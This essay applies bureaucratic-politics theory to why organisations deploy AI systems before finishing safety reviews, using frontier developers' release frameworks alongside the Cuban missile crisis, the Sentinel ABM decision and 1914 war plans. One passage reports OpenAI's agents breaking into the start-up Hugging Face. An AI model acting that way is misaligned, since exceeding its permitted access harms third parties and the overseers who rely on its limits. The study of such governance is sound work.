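# Organisational interests and the premature deployment of AI systems

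## What counts as premature deployment, and who inside an organisation decides?

Organisations sometimes deploy a system before finishing its safety review, or despite the review's findings. One explanation is that some units inside the organisation benefit from early deployment, because it serves their doctrine, their members' careers and their engineering commitments, and that these units persuade its leaders to allow it.

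The explanation draws on the theory of bureaucratic politics, which holds that decisions result from bargaining among officials whose positions shape what they want. A unit is any part of an organisation with its own task, budget and leadership, such as a product team, a safety team or an armed service. Its organisational interest is what the unit or its members gain or lose from a decision, which can differ from the interest of the whole organisation. For example, a product team may win praise for a launch that later gets the company sued. The theory was developed to explain governments, but this section defines its terms using the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), because they have published their rules for release.

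### Deployment, safety review and release gate

Deployment means putting a system into use, and it comes in degrees. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, in coordination with the US government, and planned to release them to ordinary users some weeks later (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity*, 2026). In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a few vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). Whether a company finished its review before deployment therefore depends on which users' access counts as deployment.

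A safety review consists of the tests and judgements meant to establish whether a system is safe enough for a given use. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for the gravest risks, staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. "High" means that the model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" means that the model creates an unprecedented route to such harm. Staff record the results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report then lists how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, and the remaining risk. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by judging all the evidence, not by test scores alone, so staff can complete every document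 and still disagree about what the review found.

A release gate is a point in development that a system may pass only with a named person's or body's approval.

Premature deployment means putting a system into use before the organisation has completed and acted on the safety review that its own rules or a binding outside rule require. A launch is therefore premature if testers finish their work and report a serious fault, but leaders go ahead without addressing it.

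Under this definition, a company with lax rules can release a dangerous system without the release counting as premature. Companies also rewrite their rules. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists four versions of its safety policy that took effect between February and May of that year, and a fifth, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), followed in July. Anyone judging a release has to find the version in force on the release date and ask separately whether the company had loosened it beforehand. Still, the definition lets an outsider check a company's conduct against its written rules without first deciding how much risk society should accept.

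### Why the outcome does not settle the question

People who know how a launch turned out tend to judge the decision to launch by that outcome, which can mislead them. In an invented example, a group of companies makes 1,000 launches and skips the required review in 100 of them. Harm follows 10% of the unreviewed launches and 2% of the reviewed ones, so 10 harmful launches had no review and 18 had one. Nearly two-thirds of the harmful launches were therefore fully reviewed, while 90 of the 100 unreviewed launches did no harm. Learning that a launch did harm raises the probability that its review was skipped from 10% to about 36%, which is some evidence but too weak to replace the record of what people did and knew.

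Anthropic has reported a shortfall that caused no evident damage. In an October 2024 review of the first year of its policy, the company said it had completed its latest evaluations three days late. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. That may well be right, but the company was judging its own conduct, and the work still fell short of the policy. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing, so evaluations finished three days after the old deadline would no longer count as late.

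A bad outcome can mislead in the other direction, because it does not necessarily mean that somebody cut a review short. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged its safety assumptions had not been strong enough. That admission suggests that the review was not demanding enough.

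A dated record of the company's reasoning helps most, because it lets an inquirer judge the decision to deploy by what the company knew at the time. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail.

### From training to public release

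OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which limit what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that employees can then give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. In external deployment, the model goes to outside people and organisations, often a few at first.

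*Frontier AI regulation* (2023) argues for reviewing a model before deployment because developers find it hard to prevent misuse of a released model or stop its capabilities from spreading. Yet developers often evaluated models only after deployment, as the think tank Centre for Future Generations noted in *AI governance challenges part 2*, written while California's Senate Bill 1047 was still a proposal.

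Published rules have been less strict for internal use than for public release. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment, though a governance function may waive even that for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. If a model could greatly speed up AI research itself, the company also wants safeguards before "high-risk" internal deployment. OpenAI's 2025 rules require safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. Staff may therefore be using a model every day, within the rules, before the company has shown that the public could use it safely.

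OpenAI has published enough to show who can do what in this process. Its two frameworks give product and sales staff no formal role in the decision, so the entry for those staff describes ordinary practice in software companies.

| Who | Part in the process | Can propose | Can delay | Can veto a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and tests the model | Moving a model to the next stage | Yes, by pausing a run after an unexplained alert | No |
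| Product and sales | Build the product, deal with customers | A launch, its date and its form | Only by withholding their own work | No |
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews capabilities and safeguards | Approval, more tests or stronger safeguards | Yes, unless leaders decide without it | No |
| Security | Protects the model and its surroundings | Stronger controls | Yes, by pausing a run after an unexplained alert | No stated power |
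| Legal and compliance | Check that staff follow the framework | Changes to the governance framework | No stated power | No stated power |
| Chief executive or delegate | Makes the final decision and funds the safeguards | Any course | Yes | Yes |
| Board | Oversees through its Safety and Security Committee | A revised course | Yes | Yes, by reversing the decision |

Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has expected its safety, security and research teams to stop an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This new power to pause affects training and testing more than launches.

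The position of the Safety Advisory Group, which advises but does not decide, matters most for the explanation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can choose whether to reappoint them. Leaders can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster", in the framework's word. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The group does have the final say on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, and a request for further tests takes time to satisfy. But a chief executive who launches against the group's advice breaks no procedural rule, even if the launch is premature as defined above.

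One person makes the go/no-go decision, so a unit that wants an early launch and a unit that wants more testing must both persuade the same leader, and can appeal only to the board. When OpenAI announced that the board's committee would become independent, it said the committee had reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, an earlier OpenAI model. These powers may change, because OpenAI has said it will rewrite the 2025 framework.

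Other developers organise approval differently. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer and the vice president for responsibility, evaluates research and projects. According to ConductAtlas, a secondary summary of Google DeepMind's framework, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case before general release, so silence or a recommendation alone would not be enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

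According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, may request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that both the board and the Trust must approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on the argument that rivals' models already pose the same danger.

### Three kinds of organisational interest

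A doctrinal interest grows out of a unit's settled belief about how its work should be done, which the unit teaches its members and uses to justify its resources. In an update for the Paris AI Action Summit, OpenAI (2025) named iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in steps and improving the safeguards as problems appear in use, among the foundations of its Preparedness Framework. A product team that believes in this practice can see an early release as part of the safety work. The belief may be correct, but it also favours the team's own task.

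Career interests concern promotion, pay and standing. If a manager's yearly assessment gives her credit for each product launched but none for rightly stopping a launch, she may sincerely find the case for launching more convincing.

Engineering interests come from schedules, past investment or the wish to see a system work. Help Net Security reported that the stricter standards OpenAI set for research environments after the Hugging Face break-in caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that the company's wider monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. According to Business Today, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their workloads until they met the requirements. A researcher whose run is delayed by these checks has a reason to want them over. Neither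 report contains evidence that anyone pressed for this, and a motive alone does not show that researchers influenced any decision.

Safety staff have interests too. Their budget and standing may grow with the number of launches they must review, so decision-makers need to weigh a safety team's objections on their merits, as they would a product team's enthusiasm.

### Pressure from inside, pressure from outside, and the rival explanations

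Competition between organisations is a separate source of haste. It puts pressure on the whole company, which can lose customers or investors, and the company's safety rules can also take competition into account without any unit arguing for it. OpenAI allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it announces the adjustment, and its own safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind likewise considers what other public models can already do when it judges how much danger its own release would add.

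Competitive and internal pressures can mix, since a sales team can use a rival's launch to argue for its own. One way to separate them is to compare units in the same company. They all face the same competitors, so if they disagree about a launch date and their positions match what each stands to gain, some of the pressure is internal.

Several other explanations compete with the one about units. Leaders may want the early date themselves, and the units may only carry out the order. Competitors may force an early release whatever any unit wants. The haste may also be unintended, as staff grow used to warning signs because no harm followed earlier ones. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this drift the normalisation of deviance. Early release may also sometimes be safer, because limited use exposes faults while the system is still too weak to do much damage.

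Large organisations may more often be too slow than too fast, since every reviewer can delay a release and few of them suffer from the delay. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases and that it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet them. This is the company's own account, given in the months after a public failure, but it shows that a leading developer can delay a release.

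## How can a unit move its leader's decision?

When one person has the final say over a release, as OpenAI's chief executive does, a unit that wants an early launch has to influence that person's decision. Political scientists have mostly studied this problem in the American government, where a president can dismiss the head of a department but knows far less than the department does about its work. Graham Allison gave the subject its standard terms in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), which set out three ways of explaining what a government does and applied each to the missile crisis. He turned the article into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971 and revised it with Philip Zelikow in 1999. According to *Crisis Management and Decision-Making* (Hood, 2020), Allison and Zelikow think their analysis also fits decisions below the level of national strategy, particularly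 in organisations that face unpredictable conditions.

### Three explanations of one decision

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy spent most of a week consulting a committee of advisers, the ExCom, and then ordered a naval blockade of the island.

Most writers explain such a choice by treating the government as one person with one set of goals. Under this rational-actor model, an analyst asks what the government was trying to achieve and why the chosen action was the best way to achieve it. The model also implies that a government becomes less likely to choose an option as its drawbacks grow. The ExCom considered six options, from doing nothing to invasion. The blockade was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack. It also left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and any clash would occur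 in the Caribbean, where American forces were stronger. This account is plausible, but Allison warned that an imaginative analyst can find a rationale for almost anything a government does.

An analyst using the organisational-process model asks which routines already existed. Large organisations mostly do what they have prepared to do, so the best forecast of their behaviour tomorrow is a slight variation on today's. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike on only the missiles in Cuba. The Air Force, however, started from an existing plan for a massive attack on the island and proposed an operation that needed at least 500 sorties. American manuals classed the missiles as mobile, and the Air Force would promise no more than 90% effectiveness. A closer examination in the second week showed that moving the missiles took six days, but Kennedy had already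 chosen the blockade. The officers could have produced this result by following their manuals, without any scheming.

The bureaucratic-politics model, finally, explains a decision by who took part, what each person wanted, and how much power each had. It predicts a bargained outcome, which may match nobody's first preference. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the president's brother Robert Kennedy and the president's counsel Theodore Sorensen came to support the blockade. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), the director of the CIA and several others wanted an air strike. Allison argues that President Kennedy paid attention to who supported each option as well as to what they said, and that he trusted the blockade's supporters most.

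These accounts overlap, since the Air Force's estimate came out of a routine and the blockade's supporters then used it as an argument. But the two accounts require different evidence. Routine can produce a hasty deployment that nobody sought. To show that bureaucratic politics produced it, an inquirer has to find people with a stake in the outcome who acted to bring it about.

### "Where you stand depends on where you sit"

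This aphorism, which Allison credits to the political scientist Don K. Price, is the theory's best-known claim. It means that an official's position in the organisation is a good guide to the policy they will support. Allison claims high reliability only for large classes of issues, such as budgets and equipment purchases. In the dispute over the B-36 bomber, for example, nobody was surprised that an admiral called the aircraft a bad gamble while the Secretary of the Air Force praised its ability to destroy distant targets.

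The claim does not imply that officials are cynical. People who run an organisation receive its information, work with its staff and have to keep up morale, so its needs come to look like the country's. In *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Clayton cites a 1972 article in which Allison and Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, say that senior bureaucrats' main interest is the health of their organisation. That health depends on the organisation's influence, its missions and the capabilities it needs to carry them out.

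Rank matters as well as department. A president tries to keep options open until the uncertainties are resolved. Department heads need allies among their equals. Officials further down frame most of the problems and write most of the proposals, but they have to get their superiors' attention and make them confident in a course of action.

Allison also limited the claim. Officials bring what he calls "baggage" to their posts, including earlier commitments, personal debts and sensitivities, and this can outweigh the interest of the office. The concession is sensible, but it weakens the prediction, because an observer can attribute any position a department head takes to either her post or her baggage. The aphorism is testable only if the observer writes down what each post should favour before learning what its occupant said.

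### The means of influence

A unit can influence a leader by controlling the information and options that reach her. Suppose a chief executive would rate launching a product now at 6 out of 10, launching in six weeks after more tests at 8, and cancelling it at 2. If the product team describes only the immediate launch and the cancellation, she will choose to launch now, although she would have preferred the delay. The team has told her nothing false, and she has used her full authority. She could ask for another option, but only if she suspects one exists. In the Cuban missile crisis, the ExCom asked repeatedly about the size of the proposed air strike but still went a week without a properly worked-out limited version.

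Subordinates can also hold back information because they anticipate what the leader wants to hear. In August 1962 the CIA's director, John McCone, told Kennedy that he suspected the Soviet Union of preparing to install offensive missiles in Cuba. McCone then went abroad and sent his deputy a series of telegrams about this, but the deputy knew that Kennedy had been sceptical and was reluctant to circulate them outside the agency.

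Allison uses the term "action-channels" for the set routes by which a matter reaches a decision. Weapons purchases, for instance, go through the annual budget. A channel determines who takes part, when they enter, what advantages they have and which department will carry out the decision. A unit with a strong case but no place in the channel may learn of the decision too late to object. Much of the struggle over a decision can therefore be about which meeting should make it.

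Deadlines make busy people attend to an issue and limit how long they can think about it. They also favour people who sound confident. Allison observes that officials who hesitate lose the chance to take part, and that those who are unsure lose to others who are sure, so people argue firmly for options they think only slightly better than the alternative. This puts a safety reviewer who honestly reports inconclusive tests at a disadvantage.

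A unit may also look for allies outside the organisation. Congressional committees, interest groups and suppliers can make it harder for a president to refuse a department's request.

Finally, a unit can change a decision through how it carries it out. During the blockade, Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. According to published accounts, the Navy obeyed. But Allison inferred from the time and place of one boarding that the destroyer involved had probably stayed on the original line, though he admits that his reconstruction is partly speculative. If he is right, Kennedy did not get what he had ordered, even though he was following the operation almost hour by hour.

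### How the Johnson administration came to deploy Sentinel

Several of these means appear in the 1967 American decision to deploy an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which was meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. Halperin (1972), who took part in the case as a deputy assistant secretary of defense, analysed it in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*.

By the end of 1966 the Army's system, Nike-X, was far enough along that production might be feasible. The Soviet Union had begun to build an ABM system around Moscow, and China had tested a nuclear-armed missile. The Joint Chiefs wanted an immediate decision to deploy. They proposed a thin defence of the whole country and a denser one around 25 cities, to begin operating in fiscal year 1972.

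Their positions matched their organisations' interests fairly well. Time's *The ABM* reports that the Army, which had jurisdiction over land-based ABMs, pressed particularly hard. General Earle Wheeler, the Army officer who chaired the Joint Chiefs, argued that a full system might save between 50 and 80 million American lives in an all-out war. The Air Force, which operated bombers and long-range missiles, preferred a thin defence and more reliance on those weapons, according to Time's *The Missing Card*. Halperin says that the prime contractor, the telephone company AT&T, wanted the work because its part in air and missile defence helped it ward off an antitrust suit that would have removed its research laboratories and manufacturing arm from the Bell telephone system. He nevertheless thinks that contractors did little more than supply supporters with arguments and help to stir up Congress.

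McNamara opposed a large system. He thought the Soviet Union could defeat it by firing more warheads and decoys than there were interceptors, and would build more offensive missiles in response. Both countries would then have spent a great deal of money without improving their positions. The State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the president's science advisers shared many of these concerns, but none played a major part. Halperin attributes this to the rules of the game, which limited their involvement, although Secretary of State Dean Rusk could speak to the president privately. The action-channel thus left McNamara without much of the support he had elsewhere in the government.

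On 6 December 1966 McNamara and the Joint Chiefs met President Johnson in Texas to settle the defence budget. The *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) list five major issues on which McNamara and the chiefs still disagreed: the ABM, a new bomber, a new intercontinental missile, the size and structure of the Army, and the number of nuclear-powered escort ships. If Johnson had sided with McNamara on all five, he would have refused the chiefs everything they were still asking for. McNamara could also cite the seven current and former science advisers and directors of defence research who met Johnson and gave no support to a defence against a large Soviet attack.

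Johnson had to decide by January 1967, when his budget would tell Congress whether he wanted money for the system. In his message of 24 January, he said the government would continue to develop Nike-X, take no action yet to deploy it and seek talks with the Soviet Union on limiting ABMs. If the talks failed, it would reconsider. The budget included about $375 million for production. The chiefs obtained money for the weapon, McNamara obtained a delay, and Johnson avoided a final refusal to either side. Halperin relates this to leaders' more general tendency to make the smallest decision they can.

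The compromise tied further delay to progress in diplomacy, which was a weakness from McNamara's point of view. Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June but did not get a date for talks, and this left McNamara's main argument for waiting much weaker.

McNamara announced the decision in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He spent most of the speech arguing that a defence against Soviet missiles would be futile, then said that the United States would build a light system against China. He also warned of a "mad momentum" behind new nuclear weapons, and of pressure to expand the light system into a heavy one. Because the light system was directed against China, he could approve a deployment without withdrawing his case against the one the Joint Chiefs wanted.

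The argument continued after the decision. Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of Halperin's later book, recounts that the Joint Chiefs and leading senators described Sentinel as the start of a large system against the Soviet Union. The first steps in construction looked the same as they would have for such a system. Even McNamara's account shifted. In the speech he presented the defence of American missile sites as a possible addition to Sentinel. In a magazine article days later he said that the addition would go ahead, and after a meeting with NATO allies he said that nobody had yet decided.

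Sentinel shows how a subordinate body that could not dictate a decision could still get a good part of what it wanted from reluctant leaders. It is not strictly a case of premature deployment, because McNamara objected mainly to the system's purpose and its effect on the arms race, not to a missed safety review.

Halperin says that some of his statements about the participants' positions are guesses. He also draws heavily on a study by Edward Jayne, who had interviewed him, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Other writers attribute more of the pressure to Congress, domestic politics or President Johnson. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, names hawks in Congress as a source of pressure alongside the Joint Chiefs. Time judged that domestic politics counted at least as much with Johnson as international factors did, and repeated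 a joke that Sentinel was a defence against Republicans. A critic in The New York Review of Books saw the decision as McNamara's surrender to Johnson.

*Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* compares four explanations, including bureaucratic politics, and finds that each president's domestic political needs best explain the system's official purpose. Johnson presented it as a defence of the population against China, and in 1969 President Nixon turned it into a defence of American missiles against a Soviet first strike. This is good evidence about why the stated purpose changed, but weaker evidence about why a system was ready to deploy or why the Joint Chiefs' support for it could hurt a president who refused. Domestic and bureaucratic politics are probably both needed to explain the decision, but we cannot say confidently from the record how much each contributed.

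### Can a leader simply say no?

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that the theory badly underrates presidents. He pointed out that a president appoints the heads of departments, who tend to share his values and who lose their posts if they disagree with him too much. The president also decides whom to consult, and Krasner called "the President's ear" the most important action-channel. Robert Kennedy had no official claim to a part in the missile crisis, but he was central to it because his brother wanted him there.

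Krasner also found officials whose views did not reflect the interests of their offices. In the missile crisis, Secretary of Defense McNamara was among the most cautious advisers, and in the 1966 and 1967 debates over Vietnam he argued for diplomacy while the Secretary of State defended the military. A supporter of the theory can reply that McNamara's office was above the armed services and that his job was to restrain their budget claims. This reply has some force, but it redefines the interests of his office after the fact.

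Krasner also rechecked Allison's evidence. In October 1962, ten days passed between the decision to send a spy plane over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles. Allison attributed the delay largely to a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over who should fly. Krasner counted only five days of quarrelling and attributed the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. More importantly, he argued that Kennedy himself ruled out diplomacy and inaction at the start, and that another president might have chosen differently.

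In his view, units make policy on their own only where a president is not paying attention, and a president's attention depends on his values. He also drew the moral conclusion that the theory gives leaders an excuse, because they can blame the bureaucracy for their own choices. The political scientist Robert Art made a related criticism in 1973, stressing the assumptions that presidents and their senior advisers share and the influence of domestic politics on both.

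Krasner conceded two points that matter for release decisions. A leader who is short of time may have to accept the options she is given, even if she could have improved them with more time. He also found Allison more convincing about how organisations carry out decisions than about how leaders reach them. During the blockade, for example, the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before Kennedy and his advisers knew that it had made contact with Russian ships.

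Sentinel also suggests that a unit can influence a leader's decision by making one of the choices politically damaging, even if the leader remains free to choose. Johnson was paying attention, met both the chiefs and the scientists, and could have refused the system. But refusing would have hurt his standing with Congress and the military, and the chiefs could help make that damage worse.

Other criticism concerns the theory's logic. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) observed that earlier critics had paid surprisingly little attention to this logic, and concluded that all three models needed substantial reformulation. One difficulty is clear in the bureaucratic-politics model, which allows officials to pursue national, organisational and personal interests, adds their personalities and bargaining skill, and leaves room for confusion and mistakes. With so many causes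 and no rule for weighing them, an analyst can fit the model to nearly any outcome. Allison himself saw part of the problem, writing that the model demanded an overwhelming amount of information and asking how anyone could simplify it.

Edward Rhodes tried a simpler and harsher test in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994). The US Navy's aviators, submariners and surface-ship officers form three rival communities, each with an interest in more money for its own kind of equipment. The Navy's top officer, the Chief of Naval Operations, comes from one of them. If position and career shape policy, spending should tilt towards the chief's community during his term. Rhodes found that it did not, and that prevailing ideas about what a navy is for explained the Navy's purchases better than the chief's background did.

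The result is a problem for the theory because the conditions favoured it. The stakes were clear, the outcome was measurable, and Allison expected position to predict best on issues such as budgets. The theory has two possible defences. Ships take years to build, so a chief may leave office before his preferences show in the accounts. He may also have to satisfy all three communities in order to run the Navy, in which case bargaining would keep their shares steady. But under the second defence, steady shares and shifting shares would be equally good evidence of bargaining, so the theory would make no testable prediction about them. Rhodes's finding also concerns the leader's own background more than pressure from below. It is a good reason not to infer a decision from a leader's career, but a weaker reason to dismiss the influence of units whose lobbying is on record.

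### When the theory should hold, and what would show it

The criticisms narrow the theory and make it more useful. Units should have most influence when the leader has no settled view or is dividing her attention among many decisions. They should also have more influence when she depends on them for information she cannot check and work only they can do, and when the date is close. Their stakes must differ clearly, or they have nothing to bargain over. If the leader already wants the early date, the units may still try to influence her, but their efforts explain little of her decision.

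The strength of the opposing unit also matters. Drezner (2000) argued in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy* that agencies built around an idea or mission face a trade-off between surviving and thriving. A safety team may face a similar trade-off, since staying apart from the product staff makes it easier to protect its purpose but may give it less say in their daily choices. Krasner's point about appointments also applies, because a leader who selects her own safety reviewers, as OpenAI's leadership does, has partly decided in advance how hard they will push back.

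The most telling evidence about a release decision would be a dated record of what each unit recommended before the leader chose. The theory gains support if the recommendations follow the units' stakes and the final decision moved towards one unit's position after that unit lobbied. The leader's briefing papers would show whether there was a realistic option to delay and who estimated its cost. Meeting records would show whether the safety reviewers joined the discussion while the release date was still open or after the company had promised it to customers.

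The form of the decision can also be a sign of bargaining, which often ends in a halfway measure such as a launch to a limited group of users. A limited launch may also be prudent, so it doesn't prove that bargaining took place. Sentinel suggests checking afterwards whether different units describe the limited launch as serving different purposes, and whether staff are already building it to a scale that makes sense only for a general release.

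It would count against the theory if the leader had fixed the date before any unit asked for it, or if a product team had wanted more time and not got it. If the units with the most to gain from waiting supported the launch as strongly as everyone else, the units' positions do not explain the launch, and the inquirer should look to the leader's own aims, competitors, or assumptions that the whole organisation shared.

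## How can a unit's doctrine favour early deployment?

A product team will persuade few leaders to launch early by saying that its managers want promotion. It needs a reason that appeals to the whole company, and its doctrine can provide one. In the 1980s several political scientists studied this process in the European armies that went to war in 1914. The general staffs, the officers who planned these armies' campaigns, believed in attacking quickly, although new weapons gave defenders the advantage.

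### Why officers preferred to attack

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) draws on the study of large organisations to explain why officers may prefer attack to defence. An attacker chooses the time and place of battle and can follow a rehearsed plan, while a defender has to respond to the enemy, so attacking makes an officer's work more predictable. It also takes more troops and equipment, which helps an army justify its budget. And because an attack is complicated to plan, civilians find it harder to check or change what the officers propose. Officers can sincerely believe that attacking is better, since a plan that makes their work manageable is likely to look good to them.

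Jack Snyder's article *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (1984) compared Germany, France and Russia. According to a reader's detailed notes on the article, Snyder thought that armies generally prefer to attack, and that this preference did the most damage where relations between officers and civilian leaders had broken down.

In Germany, civilians left war planning to the general staff. Its officers expected war sooner or later, so they favoured striking before their rivals grew stronger. A plan of attack required little improvisation and left little for diplomats to do, and the promise of a short, cheap war raised the army's standing with the public. The elder Helmuth von Moltke, who had led the army to victory over Austria and France, had denied that anyone could plan a whole campaign in advance. After Alfred von Schlieffen became chief of staff in 1891,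 the staff refused even to consider Moltke's later proposal for a defensive deployment.

The link between interest and doctrine is easiest to see in France. After the Dreyfus affair, in which the army had convicted an innocent officer of treason, republican ministers cut military service to two years and wanted reservists to have a larger role in war plans. Politicians and officers agreed that short-service conscripts were fit only for defence. Officers who wanted longer service therefore had a strong motive to insist that France must attack. In 1911 General Joseph Joffre used the ideas of a group of younger officers to discredit the commander-in-chief, General Michel, who had proposed to hold the Belgian border with the help of reservists. Joffre replaced Michel and won the return of three-year service in 1913, a year before the main German attack came through Belgium.

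Russia's plan looks more like the product of bargaining. General Danilov of the general staff wanted to attack Germany, while General Alekseyev and most regional commanders wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. Both had powerful friends and no civilian could decide between them, so the army adopted both offensives and gave neither enough troops.

### How the belief survived contrary evidence

Rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence, and the Boer War had shown what entrenched riflemen could do to troops in the open. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) collects the arguments officers across Europe used to dismiss this evidence. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied commander, argued that better firearms favour the attack. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders.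 If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000.

Foch correctly counted the bullets each side would fire, but he didn't account for men behind cover being harder to hit. Suppose that one bullet in 100 hits an attacker in the open and one in 1,000 hits a defender in a trench. At the slower rate of fire, the attackers lose about ten men a minute and the defenders two. At the faster rate, they lose about 100 and 20. If the attackers need five minutes to cross the open ground, they lose roughly 50 men at the slower rate and roughly 500, a quarter of their force, at the faster one.

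Other officers accepted that defence had advantages but kept their doctrine of attack. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi agreed that defence was the stronger form of fighting but maintained that attack was far superior in the conduct of war as a whole. British and French officers argued that attacking raises morale, which would overcome firepower.

The German staff's own tests should have corrected the belief. Around 1900 its war games had shown that a small German force could hold off a French attack, so Germany could stay on the defensive in the west. In 1912 Austria-Hungary complained that it would get too little help against Russia, and the staff ran a game in which most of the German army went east. The French broke through, but the staff had added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French side and reduced the German defenders to an unrealistic number, according to the notes on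 Snyder's article. Early drafts of Schlieffen's plan also discussed weaknesses such as poor supply routes and too few troops. Later drafts left these problems out, although nobody had resolved them.

One objection in the notes is that the evidence was less one-sided than Snyder implies, because in the Russo-Japanese War only massed infantry attacks had defeated entrenched positions. This is fair, since Japan won the war, though it suffered very heavy losses. The objection makes the officers' belief more reasonable, but it does not excuse a rigged war game.

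### From a war plan to pressure for early action

Schlieffen's plan relied on Russia needing about two months to deploy its whole army. Germany would send most of its troops through Belgium, defeat France within weeks and then move them east. Each day that Russia mobilised while Germany waited would leave Germany less time to defeat France. The plan also made mobilisation almost the same as war, so German leaders could not call up the army merely as a warning.

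Civilian leaders could have asked for a different plan, but they deferred to the staff. Chancellor Bülow accepted the invasion of neutral Belgium as soon as he learned that Schlieffen intended it. Foreign Secretary Jagow later dropped the subject after a memorandum from the younger Moltke, Schlieffen's successor. On 1 August 1914, after a mistaken report that Britain might keep France out of the war, Kaiser Wilhelm II asked Moltke to send the whole army east. The Kaiser had the authority to change the plan, but the staff had prepared no other, and Moltke replied that he could not improvise the deployment of a million men.

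Van Evera explains the pressure to act early more generally. When leaders believe that attack is easy, they expect even a small advantage in numbers to bring large gains in territory, so mobilising first seems more valuable. He argues that the value of moving first depends on how secretly a state can act, how far secret action would shift the balance of forces, and how much territory that shift would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, there is no reason to hurry. Leaders who see such an advantage also conceal their plans and grievances, so diplomats have less information to work with.

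Historians and political scientists dispute how well this fits 1914. Snyder doubted that any army thought a two-day lead would win the war, since all of them assembled their troops well behind the frontier and mobilised at different times. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, goes further and rejects the whole account of Germany's entry into the war. He reads newer research as showing that the Germans had no bold plan for quick victory, did not misjudge modern warfare and did not attack for fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, German leaders knew what they were choosing, and the general staff's doctrine explains much less of the war. The evidence that officers favoured doctrines that suited them, particularly in France, is stronger than the evidence that those doctrines forced statesmen to act.

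### Soldiers who did not want to fight, or to attack

*Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (Richard Betts, 1977) found that in American decisions about the use of force after 1945, generals were on the whole no keener on war than the civilians around them. This counts against the idea that organisational interest makes officers eager for action. Military advisers differed from civilians more over how to fight. Once a president had decided to use force, they tended to want it used quickly and on a large scale. A plausible reason they were no keener to go to war is that officers answer for the troops who die if an operation goes wrong. A unit that will suffer the consequences of a failure has an interest in caution, whatever its doctrine.

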